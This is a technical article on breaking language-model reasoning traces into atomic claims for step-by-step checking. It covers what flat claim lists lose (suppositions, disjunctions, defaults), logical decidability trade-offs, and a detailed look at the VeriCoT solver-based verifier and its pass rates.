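# Splitting chain-of-thought reasoning into atomic claims without losing the argument

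## What it means to split a chain of thought into atomic claims

A chain of thought, or reasoning trace, is the text that a language model writes between a question and its answer. Models write traces mainly because doing so improves their answers. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* that another model or a person can also read a trace to look for mistakes.

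Reasoning traces are hard to read because they are long. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cuts the traces of several models into pieces of roughly a sentence each. On a mathematics competition, the traces of one model, QwQ-32B, had about 456 pieces per problem. A single verdict on that many sentences is not very useful, so researchers split the trace into small claims, check each one, and (in the better methods) record which other claims it rests on. But a list of small claims can lose parts of the argument, such as which claims were only supposed for the sake of argument, which rules have exceptions, and which conclusions were later abandoned.

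### Why check the steps as well as the answer

In ordinary use, nobody has an answer key. Someone who asks a model a tax question doesn't know the correct answer, so they can only inspect the steps in its reasoning.

A chain of thought can reach a correct answer through a wrong step. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Charlie, who was born in 2005 and lives with his parent. The question is whether he qualifies in 2023 for a benefit for children under 21 who live with a parent. A trace that puts his age at "at most 15", when it should be at most 18, still correctly concludes that he qualifies, because both ages are under 21. The same mistake would give a wrong answer if the benefit stopped at 16.

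How often this happens depends a good deal on what counts as wrong. In *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026), annotators marked every step that was not supported by the supplied documents or by a valid deduction from them. Of the traces with at least one such step, 49.5% still reached the correct answer. The test set was deliberately made up of hard cases, on which automatic judges had disagreed, so this is not a rate for traces in general. Yeadon and colleagues collected 237 solutions to hard physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of these, 154 had the right answer, and 24 of the 154 contained a false step. Most of the false steps did no harm. Some were in an approach that the model later dropped or repaired, some were in side remarks, and some were numerical errors too small to change the result. The argument for the answer itself failed in only two solutions. One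 of those questions asked, among other things, whether the resonance frequency in a model of a violin goes up or down when the player fits a mute to the bridge. The language model correctly answered "down", but gave the fall in amplitude as the reason. The frequency actually falls because the mute adds mass.

So right answers fairly often have a false step behind them but seem rarely to rest on a failed argument, at least when strong models answer this sort of question. In some fields, a failed argument matters even if it is rare. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, observe that mathematicians accept a claim because someone has proved it, and typically reject a result reached by faulty reasoning even if the number is right.

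The other common reason for checking steps is that errors spread. Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues (2026), in *VeryTrace*, describe how one arithmetic slip or unstated assumption can run through every later step and end in a conclusion that reads well and is false. This certainly happens, though less often than the picture suggests. In the models trained for long reasoning that Lee and colleagues studied, 79.6% of erroneous steps had no connection to the final answer, 14.4% fed into a wrong answer, and the remaining 6.0% fed into a right one. (A language model judged which steps were erroneous, so the percentages carry that model's mistakes.)

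It is less clear whether early errors do more damage than late ones. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that errors spread in 33.5% of cases when they came early in the trace, 27.4% in the middle and 22.5% late. In the other cases, the model bypassed or corrected them. The paper also reports that task difficulty explains more of the variation than position does. *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025) suggests that late errors do more damage. When the small model Qwen2.5-7B solved grade-school word problems, a wrong number planted in the last of four steps cut accuracy by 51.69%, compared with 14.64% for one planted in the second step. A large part of this effect may be that the model has no later step in which to catch an error in the last one. The two papers used different tasks and measures, so their results don't settle the question.

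Going by the numbers, counting false steps is of little use on its own. A checker also has to know which steps the answer depends on.

### Claims, premises and what follows from what

A claim is a statement that can be true or false. A step is a part of a trace that a method treats as a single unit, and it may contain several claims. Lee and colleagues split "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check" in two because the first half is a result and the second is a plan.

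An atomic claim is one that a method treats as too small to split further, and methods differ on how small that is. *Can We Trust LLM's Logic?* (2026) defines it as one independent fact with a subject, a verb and an object. *Graph of Verification* (2025) defines it as an indivisible unit of logic or computation, such as a single calculation, and contrasts it with a block, which can be a whole paragraph. The size of the units a method uses is called its granularity.

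A premise is a statement that a step relies on. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) require a step's premises to be sufficient on their own to verify the step, and minimal, so that the step can't be verified if any one of them is removed. Requiring minimality stops an annotator from listing everything that came before. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) imposes the same test on the language model that draws its graphs. Mukherjee and colleagues look for premises only among earlier steps, whereas Feng and colleagues also accept statements from the question, a source document and common sense.

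Premises entail a conclusion if it must be true whenever they are. An argument is valid if its premises entail its conclusion, and sound if its premises are also true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* uses two examples to show that a valid argument is different from one with a true conclusion. The first argues that all toasters are time-travel devices because all toasters are made of gold and all things made of gold are time-travel devices. This is valid, even though both premises and the conclusion are false. The second argues that John Paul II must be a pope because every pope lives at the Vatican and he lives there. This is invalid because a gardener could live there too, even though both premises and the conclusion were true when he was pope.

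The distinction causes trouble when people label real steps. Suppose that step 1 of a calculation wrongly gives 3, and step 2 adds 5 and gets 8. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tells annotators to mark step 2 as incorrect because it builds on an incorrect step. Mukherjee and colleagues call it an accumulation error, meaning a step that is valid in itself but has a faulty premise. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) discards everything after the first mistake, so step 2 gets no label. The same trace can therefore get three different sets of labels, which by itself makes error rates hard to compare across papers.

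A dependency graph records the premises of every step. Each claim is a point, and arrows run from premises to the conclusions drawn from them without ever forming a loop. These graphs tend to be sparse. Lee and colleagues found averages of 1.3 to 2.0 incoming arrows per piece across models and tasks.

The last term is expressiveness, the range of statements and inferences that a notation can represent. A notation that allows only subject, verb and object can represent "Dana opened the box" but has no obvious place for "suppose".

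### One argument, split two ways

Here is a short trace that does need such a place:

> Dana bought the item ten days ago. A refund is due within 30 days unless the box was opened. Suppose Dana opened it. Then no refund was due. But the clerk, who follows the rule, gave her one. So she did not open it.

Read "follows the rule" as meaning that the clerk gives refunds only when they are due, and "unless" as meaning that opening the box cancels the refund. The argument is then valid. If what it says about the purchase, the rule and the clerk is true, it is also sound. It works by supposing the opposite of what it wants to show and running into a conflict with the facts. Split into small claims, with each made to stand alone, it becomes this list:

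1. Dana bought the item ten days ago.
2. A refund is due within 30 days unless the box was opened.
3. Dana opened the box.
4. No refund was due to Dana.
5. The clerk follows the rule.
6. The clerk gave Dana a refund.
7. Dana did not open the box.

Claims 3 and 7 contradict each other. A checker that interprets the list as seven assertions in the trace will report a contradiction, and under that interpretation the report is correct.

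Checkers of roughly this design exist. *Reasoning-CV* (2025) describes a family of fact-checking methods that break a text into sub-claims, judge each one and combine the verdicts. In one of them the whole is true only if every part is:

$$V = v_1 \wedge v_2 \wedge \dots \wedge v_p$$

where each $v$ is the verdict on one sub-claim and $\wedge$ means "and". With Dana's list, $v_3$ and $v_7$ cannot both be true, so $V$ comes out false whatever happened in the shop. The rule suits a text that asserts everything it contains, which is what fact-checkers mostly deal with. It does not suit an argument. It also errs in the opposite direction, because the argument about the pope passes: its three sentences are true and consistent, and the conclusion still does not follow.

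The next step is to add arrows from each claim to the claim it supports. Claims 1, 2 and 3 lead to claim 4, and claims 4, 5 and 6 lead to claim 7. (If the rule means that opening the box cancels the refund at any date, the date of purchase is irrelevant, and the arrow from claim 1 fails the test of minimality and is removed.) The graph shows that "No refund was due" depends on "Dana opened the box", which the list did not show.

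The graph must record suppositions as well as arrows. The arrows from claim 7 lead back through claim 4 to claim 3, so "Dana did not open the box" seems to rest on "Dana opened the box". A checker that marks claim 3 as false, and then faults any claim with a false premise, will reject the conclusion again. Claim 7 doesn't depend on claim 4 being true, only on claim 4 following from claim 3 and conflicting with what the clerk did. The graph must therefore mark claim 3 as a supposition and show which claims fall under it and where the argument gives it up. Lee and colleagues cover part of this with the label "Assumption", which they give to a premise that the trace marks as not necessarily true and that governs the pieces depending on it. They also argue that a false step under a deliberately false assumption should be treated differently from an ordinary error. Logicians worked out a formal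 treatment of suppositions long before language models existed, and a list of sentences lacks that too.

Models do reason this way. In 1,260 traces, Lee and colleagues found 161 patterns of proof by contradiction, the form of Dana's argument, and 2,514 in which the model searched through possibilities by assuming one after another.

### What small units gain and what they lose

Splitting is still useful because small claims are easier to check. Mukherjee and colleagues had language models look for errors in mathematical solutions, and accuracy rose by 6 to 16 percentage points when the models were given each step with its premises but not the rest of the trace. Irrelevant text distracts language models, and a small claim with few premises contains little of it. When a small claim fails a check, the error is also easier to locate.

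But the links between claims carry part of the argument, and splitting can lose them. The instructions in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), a fact-checking method, call for minimal units that a reader can interpret in isolation, "while preserving identified relationships". "Dana bought the item ten days ago" meets both requirements, but "Dana opened the box" meets only the first, because it is clear in isolation but misleading without the word "suppose". *Reasoning-CV* notes that in fact-checking, a wrong split can lead to a wrong verdict on the whole even if the verdict on every part is correct.

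Researchers have proposed several solutions. Feng and colleagues translate every step into first-order logic, a formal language with exact symbols for "all", "some", "and" and "not", and use a solver (a program that tests whether formulas can all be true together) to decide whether each step follows. Mukherjee and colleagues leave the steps in ordinary language and attach to each the premises it needs. Zhong and colleagues' scheme is partly formal, with a program checking the calculations and the references between steps and a language model judging the rest. *Graph of Verification* varies the size of the unit to suit the material. These proposals differ on four questions: how finely to split the reasoning, how much meaning a translation into logic loses, how much performance a model loses by reasoning in a form that a machine can check, and, for every method that reads a trace, whether the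 written steps are the ones the model took. Translation can, for instance, turn an invalid step into a valid formula, a failure that *FaithformBench* (2026) lists as silent correction.

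## What real arguments need that a list of sentences lacks

Dana's argument failed as a list because the list had no way to express "suppose". Ordinary reasoning depends on several other devices that are also lost when every sentence has to stand alone as an assertion. Some are easy to restore, but with others, a program that checks the argument is no longer guaranteed to finish.

### What a notation has to express

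Real arguments need the connectives "and", "or", "not" and "if", and only "and" is safe to split at. Someone who says "The item was faulty or Dana changed her mind" asserts neither half. Splitting the sentence at "or" gives two claims that nobody made, and one of them may well be false. Levesque and Brachman (1985) write in *A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* that the expressive power of logic determines "not so much what can be said, but what can be left unsaid". Their example is the sentence that either Bill or George is a parent of Sue, which is useful to someone who doesn't know which of them it is.

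Case analysis shows that the same conclusion follows from each alternative in an "or" statement. Suppose Dana bought an item ten days ago, either in the shop or online, and the shop accepts returns within 30 days for shop purchases and 14 days for online ones. She is in time either way. That conclusion depends on both cases and on there being no third possibility. In a flat list, the shop purchase and the online purchase both appear as facts, rather than as alternatives.

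Quantifiers are words such as "all", "some" and "none", and the order in which they apply can change what a sentence means. "A manager approved every refund" can mean that one manager approved them all, or that each refund had some manager's approval. Both readings have the same subject, verb and object, but only the first implies that the same person approved Dana's refund and Sam's.

Necessity and possibility need their own markers. "Dana may have opened the box" is compatible with "Dana may not have opened the box", but the two contradict each other once a splitter drops "may". Two claims can also each be possible without being possible together. Dana may have been at home at noon, and she may have been in the shop at noon, but she can't have been in both places.

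Many everyday rules have exceptions. In Levesque and Brachman's example, people still believe that elephants are grey after they meet an albino one. Someone who concludes from this rule that Clyde the elephant is grey will give up that conclusion on learning that Clyde is an albino. Entailment works differently, because premises that entail a conclusion still entail it when someone adds another premise.

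Small doubts about individual claims add up over an argument. Suppose a valid argument needs seven premises, each 95% probable. The chance that all seven are true is about 70% if they are independent, and can be as low as 65% if they aren't. A checker that accepts any claim above 90% will accept all seven premises and then the conclusion, although the premises don't guarantee that the conclusion is anywhere near 90% probable. A splitter that discards remarks such as "I'm not sure about this" as padding also loses some evidence about which steps are correct. In the mathematics and science traces of three reasoning models, Lee and colleagues found that 78.1% of the steps on which the model commented favourably were correct, compared with 66.2% where it sounded unsure and 45.6% where it was negative.

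Finally, real arguments need reference across sentences. "A customer opened a box. She returned it the next day" is about one customer. Rewritten to stand alone, the second sentence becomes "A customer returned a box the next day", which could be about somebody else. Symbols in mathematical traces constantly depend on earlier lines in the same way. A model may define $x$ forty lines before using it, or redefine it when it starts a new case. In an earlier, hand-annotated version of their scheme, Lee and colleagues therefore required each step to be linked to whatever its pronouns refer to and to the definitions of all its symbols, so that a reader can judge the step from the linked pieces alone.

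### Dana's argument in symbols

Suppositions need a longer example. Let $O$ stand for "Dana opened the box", $D$ for "a refund was due" and $G$ for "the clerk gave Dana a refund". The arrow $\to$ means "if ... then", and $\neg$ means "not". On the earlier reading of "unless", opening the box cancels the refund, so $O \to \neg D$. "Unless" has another reading, which matters for translation. The clerk gives refunds only when they are due, so $G \to D$. The date of purchase doesn't matter here.

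Gerhard Gentzen and Stanisław Jaśkowski independently published the standard treatment of suppositions in 1934. It is known as natural deduction, because it follows the way mathematicians actually argue. A proof may introduce a supposition at any point, reason under it for a while, and then withdraw it. One way of writing such proofs keeps a record of what each line rests on:

| Line | Formula | In words | Obtained from | Rests on |
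|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $O \to \neg D$ | If Dana opened the box, no refund was due | premise | 1 |
| 2 | $G \to D$ | If the clerk gave a refund, one was due | premise | 2 |
| 3 | $G$ | The clerk gave a refund | premise | 3 |
| 4 | $O$ | Dana opened the box | supposition | 4 |
| 5 | $\neg D$ | No refund was due | 1 and 4 | 1, 4 |
| 6 | $D$ | A refund was due | 2 and 3 | 2, 3 |
| 7 | $\bot$ | Contradiction | 5 and 6 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
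| 8 | $\neg O$ | Dana did not open the box | 7, withdrawing 4 | 1, 2, 3 |

Line 8 uses the rule for withdrawing a supposition. If a supposition and some premises lead to a contradiction, the premises alone entail that the supposition is false. So line 4 no longer appears in the last column, even though the proof of line 8 uses it. A dependency graph with plain arrows records only the fourth column, so it made the supposition look like a premise of the conclusion.

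The flat list wrongly presented line 4, a supposition, as an assertion. It also wrongly presented line 5, "No refund was due", as an assertion. That line is false if the premises are true, because line 6 derives the opposite without any supposition. Line 7 can't be asserted either, because the contradiction also depends on the supposition. Only lines 1, 2, 3, 6 and 8 can stand in a list as they are.

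Writing the supposition into every claim that rests on it repairs the list. Line 5 becomes "If Dana opened the box, no refund was due". This is always legitimate in ordinary logic, because premises together with $O$ entail $\neg D$ exactly when the premises alone entail $O \to \neg D$. (Here the rewording also makes it clear that line 5 adds nothing to line 1.) The repair works well for one supposition. But when a trace considers three cases inside a supposition, and two sub-cases inside each, every claim in a sub-case needs three "if" conditions and is no longer small.

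Dana's argument also works without its supposition. The clerk gave a refund, so one was due. If Dana had opened the box, no refund would have been due, so she didn't open it. A checker that rearranges the argument like this will confirm the conclusion, but it will have checked a different argument from the one in the trace. That difference should matter to anyone grading the reasoning, though it won't matter to someone who only wants to know whether Dana opened the box.

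Some suppositions are never withdrawn. Proofs by contradiction and searches through cases account for 41.9% of the pieces that Lee and colleagues label as assumptions. Their annotation guide also covers conventional assumptions, such as standard temperature and pressure in a chemistry problem, and uncertain values. If the model never revisits one of these, the final answer still depends on it, and the last column of a table like Dana's should show that.

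### What each gain costs

A logic is decidable if some procedure always stops and correctly reports whether an argument is valid. Propositional logic, which has only the connectives, is decidable. Dana's argument, for example, has three letters and therefore eight combinations of true and false to check. All three premises are true only when $G$ and $D$ are true and $O$ is false, so $\neg O$ follows.

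With $n$ letters there are $2^n$ combinations of truth values. Propositional validity is co-NP-complete. An invalid argument always has a short certificate, a combination that makes the premises true and the conclusion false, and no problem with short certificates of this kind is harder. Nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe that there isn't one. Case analysis shows why checking can take so long. In an example from lecture slides by Brachman and Levesque (2005), each statement offers a choice between two equations, so 30 statements produce about a billion systems of equations to solve. Real problems rarely require a solver to try every combination, and solvers routinely handle formulas with many thousands of letters.

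First-order logic adds quantifiers over individuals. Every valid first-order argument has a proof, so a program that lists all possible proofs will eventually find it. For an invalid argument, the program may search forever. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved independently in 1936 that no procedure gives the right answer in every case. Consider this argument:

> Every event comes after some event. If one event comes after a second, and the second after a third, then the first comes after the third. So some event comes after itself.

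The conclusion is true in any world with finitely many events, because going back from event to event must eventually lead to a repeat. But it can be false in a world with an infinite past, so the argument is invalid. A search for a proof will therefore fail, and so will a search for a counterexample that only tries ever larger finite worlds. A more sophisticated program could recognise that this argument is invalid, but Church and Turing proved that no program can do so for every invalid argument.

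Pure first-order logic is also clumsy with numbers. It can express "there are two stars" as "there is a star, and another star, and they are different", but Levesque and Brachman calculate that "There are a hundred billion stars in the Milky Way" would need on the order of $10^{22}$ such clauses. Adding arithmetic to the language avoids this. Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that the theory of whole numbers with addition is decidable, although the worst cases take an enormous amount of time. This theory can express "three instalments of $x$ make up the price", because $3x$ is $x + x + x$. It can't express "$n$ instalments of $x$", which multiplies two unknowns. If a language lets unknown whole numbers be multiplied freely, no procedure can decide all its statements, or even list all the true ones. Multiplying given numbers is harmless, since a program can compute $17 \times 23$. Alfred Tarski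 found that the real numbers, unlike the whole numbers, stay decidable with both addition and multiplication, so a program may be able to check a step about lengths but not a similar step about numbers of people.

Higher-order logic also quantifies over properties, as in "Dana has every quality that a good clerk needs". If "every" ranges over all properties whatsoever, Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem implies that no mechanical proof system can prove all the valid arguments. Proof assistants such as Isabelle/HOL use higher-order logic anyway. Their rules never prove an invalid argument, and the valid ones they miss seldom come up.

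The other devices differ in how much harder they make reasoning. Adding "necessarily" and "possibly" to propositional logic leaves the usual systems decidable, and so does adding probabilities. Rules with exceptions, or defaults, add more difficulty. Levesque and Brachman find it paradoxical that people seem to use defaults to save effort, when the best formal accounts of the time made reasoning harder with defaults than without them.

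To test whether premises entail a conclusion, a solver searches for a way to make the premises true and the conclusion false. The conclusion doesn't follow if the solver finds one, and does follow if it proves that none exists. The solver returns "unknown" when it can do neither, because it ran out of time or memory or because the formula uses quantifiers or multiplication in a way its methods can't handle. "Unknown" therefore means that the search was inconclusive, which is easy to confuse with the premises leaving a question open. For example, without the premise that the clerk gave a refund, Dana may or may not have opened the box. A solver can prove that this question is open by finding one situation consistent with the remaining premises in which Dana opened the box and another in which Dana didn't.

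Levesque and Brachman discuss a theorem prover that answers "unknown" after a fixed time. They consider this a much less serious error than answering "yes" when the truth is "no". But they object that nobody can then specify what the program computes, because its answers depend on the quality of its search as well as on what the premises imply. The same applies to step checkers. If a checker counts "unknown" as a failure, its error rate will change with the time limit.

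### Levesque and Brachman's trade-off

Levesque and Brachman's paper is about knowledge representation, the study of how to store facts so that a program can reason with them. They wanted a program that could determine whether a sentence follows from the facts it has stored. They argue that a more expressive language makes this harder, so any system that reasons automatically and correctly must either limit what it can represent or allow unlimited reasoning effort.

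A database takes little computation to query. It might list a university's courses with their departments, assuming that the list is complete and that different codes mean different courses. A program can then find how many courses the computer science department offers by counting rows. Suppose it finds two, csc248 and csc373. Now add that csc148 or csc149 (or both) also belongs to the department, and that csc373 is the department's only odd-numbered course. The answer is now three, because csc149 is ruled out and csc148 must therefore belong. Counting rows won't give that answer, and the database has no way to store the "or".

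A small addition to a language can make reasoning in it much harder. Levesque and Brachman compare two small languages for describing classes of things. Both allow descriptions such as "a person whose every friend is a doctor". The richer one can also restrict the friends, as in "a person whose every male friend is a doctor". The task is to decide whether everything that fits one description must also fit another. In the poorer language, the time needed grows with the square of the length of the descriptions. In the richer one, the problem is at least as hard as propositional validity, even though neither language contains "or" or "not". The proof translates propositional formulas into descriptions, so any fast way of comparing descriptions would also be a fast way of testing validity. *The Tractability of Subsumption in Frame-Based Description Languages* (Brachman and Levesque, 1984), an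 earlier paper on the same result, calls the difficulty of this task "perilously sensitive to small changes in the representation language".

They don't conclude that one language is best, because the choice depends on how long the user can wait for an answer. Someone working on an open problem in mathematics may be happy to wait months for a theorem prover, but a robot that needs to know where its umbrella is can't wait that long. They also point out that using English doesn't avoid the problem, because English can express at least as much as first-order logic. When a method leaves claims in ordinary language, a language model can always judge them quickly, but only by giving up the guarantee that its answer is right.

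This matters much less than the theorems suggest when each query is a single small step. Levesque and Brachman were worried about programs that must find a whole chain of inferences. In a reasoning trace, the model has already proposed the chain, and the checker only has to confirm one link at a time. A typical piece in Lee and colleagues' graphs has only one or two incoming arrows. A propositional step with ten letters has 1,024 combinations of truth values, which a computer can check almost instantly. A small first-order step that is valid usually has a short proof too. Levesque and Brachman considered a similar division of labour, in which the automatic part does only easy inferences and the rest of the system plans the hard ones. They warned against making the automatic part too weak. For example, a program that only looks up sentences would fail to find "$p$ or $q$" if it had stored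 "$q$ or $p$".

A short step can still be hard to check. The claim "There are three whole numbers, some of them negative, whose cubes add up to 42" fits on one line, but mathematicians only found such numbers in 2019, after a huge computer search, and each has 17 digits. If a model writes a step like this without giving the numbers, splitting the rest of the trace won't make that step easier to check.

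Some checks require more than a single step and its premises. To check whether a trace's claims are consistent, a checker needs all of them. It may also need the rest of the trace when a step relies on a default, a rule that allows exceptions. For example, "Clyde is an elephant, so he is grey" is reasonable given that Clyde is an elephant and elephants are normally grey, but wrong if the trace mentioned forty lines earlier that Clyde is an albino. A checker that sees only the two premises named for the step will approve it. Restricting the checker to a step's own premises helped the models in Mukherjee and colleagues' experiments on mathematics, and it is safe when checking whether those premises entail the conclusion, but it is unsafe for steps that rely on defaults.

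### Sentences that assert nothing

Even a very expressive logic represents only statements, but much of a trace consists of other things, such as plans, questions and doubts. A plan such as "let me try coordinates" is neither true nor false, and neither is a question. "That seems too large" expresses doubt about another claim. An abandoned attempt does consist of statements, but the model no longer uses them.

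*Deconstructing Long Chain-of-Thought* (Luo, Song et al., 2025) finds the same four parts in the long traces of QwQ and DeepSeek-R1: restating the problem, exploring approaches, verifying the result, and summing up with a final answer. Its method, DLCoT, divides traces into these parts. The task in its sample trace is to prove that the line joining the midpoints of two sides of a triangle is parallel to the third side and half as long. The trace begins with a theorem about parallel lines, an expression of confusion, and an attempt with similar triangles that gets stuck on the angles. It then proves both results with coordinates and returns to similar triangles for a second proof. DLCoT groups the early false starts with restating the problem, so its boundaries are approximate.

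Other researchers have counted such passages sentence by sentence. *Thought Anchors* (2025) used GPT-4o to label the sentences in traces on mathematical problems. Plans made up 15.5% of the sentences, expressions of uncertainty, including backtracking, 14.0%, calculation 32.7%, and the recall of facts 20.1%. In *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2025) sorted 410,991 sentences from 15 models into categories taken from research on how people solve mathematical problems. They measured each category's share of the text in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. In the seven models whose full reasoning was visible, planning, tentative exploration and comments on progress together made up between 16% and 22% of the text. For DeepSeek-R1, planning made up 5.67%, exploration 9.21%, comments on progress 1.54%, and verification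 another 10.16%. Exploration made up 2.58% of the text from GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model.

These percentages sort sentences by purpose, which doesn't quite match whether they assert anything. Exploration includes many claims prefaced by "maybe", and verification is mostly ordinary calculation. Some sentences also serve two purposes. For example, one sentence cited the fact that Z is a midpoint and proposed a formula for locating X. One of Lee and colleagues' annotators labelled it as reasoning and another as planning. Still, roughly a sixth to a third of a long mathematical trace seems to be material that a checker shouldn't mark simply as true or false. Similarly, in the 30 traces that Lee and colleagues annotated by hand, only 41.0% of the links between pieces ran from a premise to a conclusion. Many of the others joined a plan to the step that carried it out, or a result to the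 next plan. Lee and colleagues also note that automatic step scorers often mistake plans and reflections for errors.

Abandoned attempts are harder to recognise than plans because the sentences themselves don't show that the attempt was abandoned. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes traces as alternating between stretches of computation and "answer proposals", sentences that contain an answer and after which the model could plausibly stop. Typically the model continues with a statement that it will check or revise. "So the answer is 45" may therefore be the conclusion of the trace or the end of an abandoned attempt, and a splitter needs the sentences that follow to distinguish the two.

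Luo and colleagues tried the simplest way of handling failures, which is to delete them, on traces used to train smaller models. Removing repeated approaches raised most of the models' test scores. Removing the erroneous approaches and steps as well lowered ten of the twelve scores. The largest drop, from 53.3% to 40.0%, was on a mathematics competition with only 30 problems, so it amounts to four problems, but the direction is fairly consistent across the scores. Luo and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the loss of examples of self-correction, since the model had gone on to correct many of the deleted mistakes. *D-COT* (2026) attributes them to the loss of variety in the approaches, and objects that the effectiveness of Luo and colleagues' method, DLCoT, is unverified outside mathematics.

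A checker, unlike a training process, can ignore a dropped attempt without harming a model, but it shouldn't assume the attempt was wrong. Lee and colleagues looked at places where a model explicitly corrected an earlier step. Their automatic judge rated 84% of the corrections as right, but it also rated 64% of the replaced steps as right.

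## Translate every step into logic and let a solver decide

A language model can judge whether a step follows, but it may give a different verdict when it reads the same step again. The only way to check its verdict is to judge the step again. In *LogicTrack*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) cite these inconsistent verdicts as a reason to use solvers instead. In *Safe*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) object that models trained to score steps return a number with no evidence to support it.

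A solver returns the same verdict for the same formulas, unless its search hits a time limit. It can often produce a counterexample when a step doesn't follow, and anyone with another solver can confirm a step that does. Confident wording makes no difference because the formula leaves it out. Perhaps the best argument for full translation is that it narrows what people can disagree about. Someone who rejects the conclusion that Charlie qualifies for his benefit must either name a premise they think is false or point to a formula they think is a mistranslation.

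A solver offers these advantages only after a language model has translated the trace into formulas and, usually, supplied premises that the trace left out. The value of the solver's verdict therefore depends heavily on how well the model does both.

### How VeriCoT checks a trace

VeriCoT, the system that Feng and colleagues built, takes a question, any source documents, and a finished trace divided into steps. It goes through the steps in order and keeps a growing set of accepted formulas. Each step goes through up to four stages:

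1. A language model translates the step into a formula. If it can't, VeriCoT labels the step "untranslatable".
2. The solver Z3 tests whether the accepted formulas contradict the new one. If they do, the label is "contradiction".
3. Z3 tests whether the accepted formulas entail the new one. If they do, the step passes.
4. Otherwise, the model looks for premises in the question, the documents or common sense that would make the step follow. VeriCoT discards any that conflict with the accepted formulas and adds the rest. If the step still doesn't follow, the label is "ungrounded".

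A trace passes only if every step does.

VeriCoT writes its formulas in SMT-LIB, a standard input language for solvers. It uses a part of the language that covers quantifiers and arithmetic without products of unknowns. The translator can also introduce new symbols, such as one for a person's age. Z3 has no built-in connection between age and year of birth, so a formula has to state it.

The translator builds up a vocabulary as it goes. It first tries to express each step with the symbols already in use, because if one step used "age" and another "years old", Z3 would treat them as unrelated. In Feng and colleagues' example, the vocabulary after the first step includes Charlie, Bob, birth years and who lives with whom, but nothing for ages, so the first attempt to translate "Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023" fails. A second prompt then adds symbols for the current year and for a person's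 age in a given year, and the translator tries again. It can repeat this up to three times.

The full example below uses shortened symbols. $\forall x$ means "for every $x$", $\exists y$ means "there is a $y$", $c$ is Charlie, and $b$ is Bob.

| Step | Formula | Added premise | Source of premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob | $born(c) = 2005 \wedge lives(c,b) \wedge parent(b,c)$ | The same formula | Question |
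| Charlie is at most 18 in 2023 | $age(c, 2023) \le 18$ | $\forall x, y:\ age(x,y) \le y - born(x)$ | Common sense |
| A child of 18 or under who lives with a parent qualifies | $\forall x:\ (age(x,2023) \le 18 \wedge \exists y\,(lives(x,y) \wedge parent(y,x))) \to qualifies(x)$ | The same rule with $< 21$ in place of $\le 18$ | Document |
| So Charlie qualifies in 2023 | $qualifies(c)$ | None | |

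The first premise repeats the step, which is fine because the step is given in the question. The second fills a gap that a human reader wouldn't notice. The third is a stronger rule from the document, and it entails the step because anyone who is 18 or under is also under 21. The last step then follows from the accepted formulas alone.

### Problems in the Charlie example

Feng and colleagues remark that if the trace had put Charlie's age at "at most 15", VeriCoT would have reported a contradiction with the premise about birth years. With the formulas they give, it wouldn't. The premise only sets an upper limit, which is that Charlie's age in 2023 is no more than $2023 - 2005 = 18$. An age of 10 is within that limit, and it also makes "at most 15" true. The wrong claim is therefore unproved but possible. To contradict it, VeriCoT would also need a lower limit, such as

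$$\forall x, y:\ age(x,y) \ge y - born(x) - 1$$

which makes Charlie at least 17. Feng and colleagues kept the remark in the version that they published at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2026.

The difference matters because VeriCoT immediately fails a step that contradicts the accepted formulas, but sends a step that is merely unproved to premise generation, where the model tries to find support for it. Suppose the model generates the premise "Nobody born in 2005 was older than 15 in 2023". This is false, but it is consistent with every formula accepted so far and it entails the step. Unless something other than the solver rejects the premise, "Charlie is at most 15" will pass.

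The final formula, $qualifies(c)$, also drops the year from the trace's conclusion that Charlie qualifies in 2023. This is harmless when the question is about a single year. If the trace also covered 2030, when Charlie will be over 21, then "qualifies in 2023" and "does not qualify in 2030" would become $qualifies(c)$ and $\neg qualifies(c)$, and Z3 would report a contradiction even though both claims are true.

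VeriCoT can't handle Dana's argument as written either, because it only adds formulas and so can't withdraw a supposition. If the translator writes "Suppose Dana opened the box" as the plain claim $O$, the facts don't support the step and the trace fails, even though the argument is valid. To avoid this, the translator would have to add the "if" conditions described earlier.

### How many traces pass

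Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT on three sets of questions. ProofWriter has artificial puzzles made of simple facts and rules, BioASQ has biomedical questions with research abstracts, and SARA has questions about US tax law. The system ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, a 2024 model, so a newer model might translate more of the steps.

| | ProofWriter | BioASQ | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces that pass | 45.2% | 25.3% | 15.2% |
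| Correct answers among traces that pass | 94.1% | 84.3% | 87.0% |
| Correct answers among all traces | 75.8% | 81.4% | 80.0% |
| Traces that pass without generated premises | 3.3% | 2.9% | 0.6% |

The pass rates are low partly because every step must pass. If each step independently had a 67% chance of passing, about 14% of five-step traces would pass. The two other methods Feng and colleagues tried did worse, with pass rates between 1.5% and 14.8%. "Ungrounded" was the most common reason for failure.

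Traces that pass are more likely to have the right answer, but the difference varies a lot by dataset. Based on the published figures, traces that failed had the right answer about 61% of the time on ProofWriter, 80% on BioASQ and 79% on SARA. So passing is informative on ProofWriter, where the questions already resemble logic. On BioASQ, traces that passed were right only about four percentage points more often than traces that failed, and fewer than 100 passed, so the difference could easily be chance. Failing is weak evidence of a wrong answer on both BioASQ and SARA.

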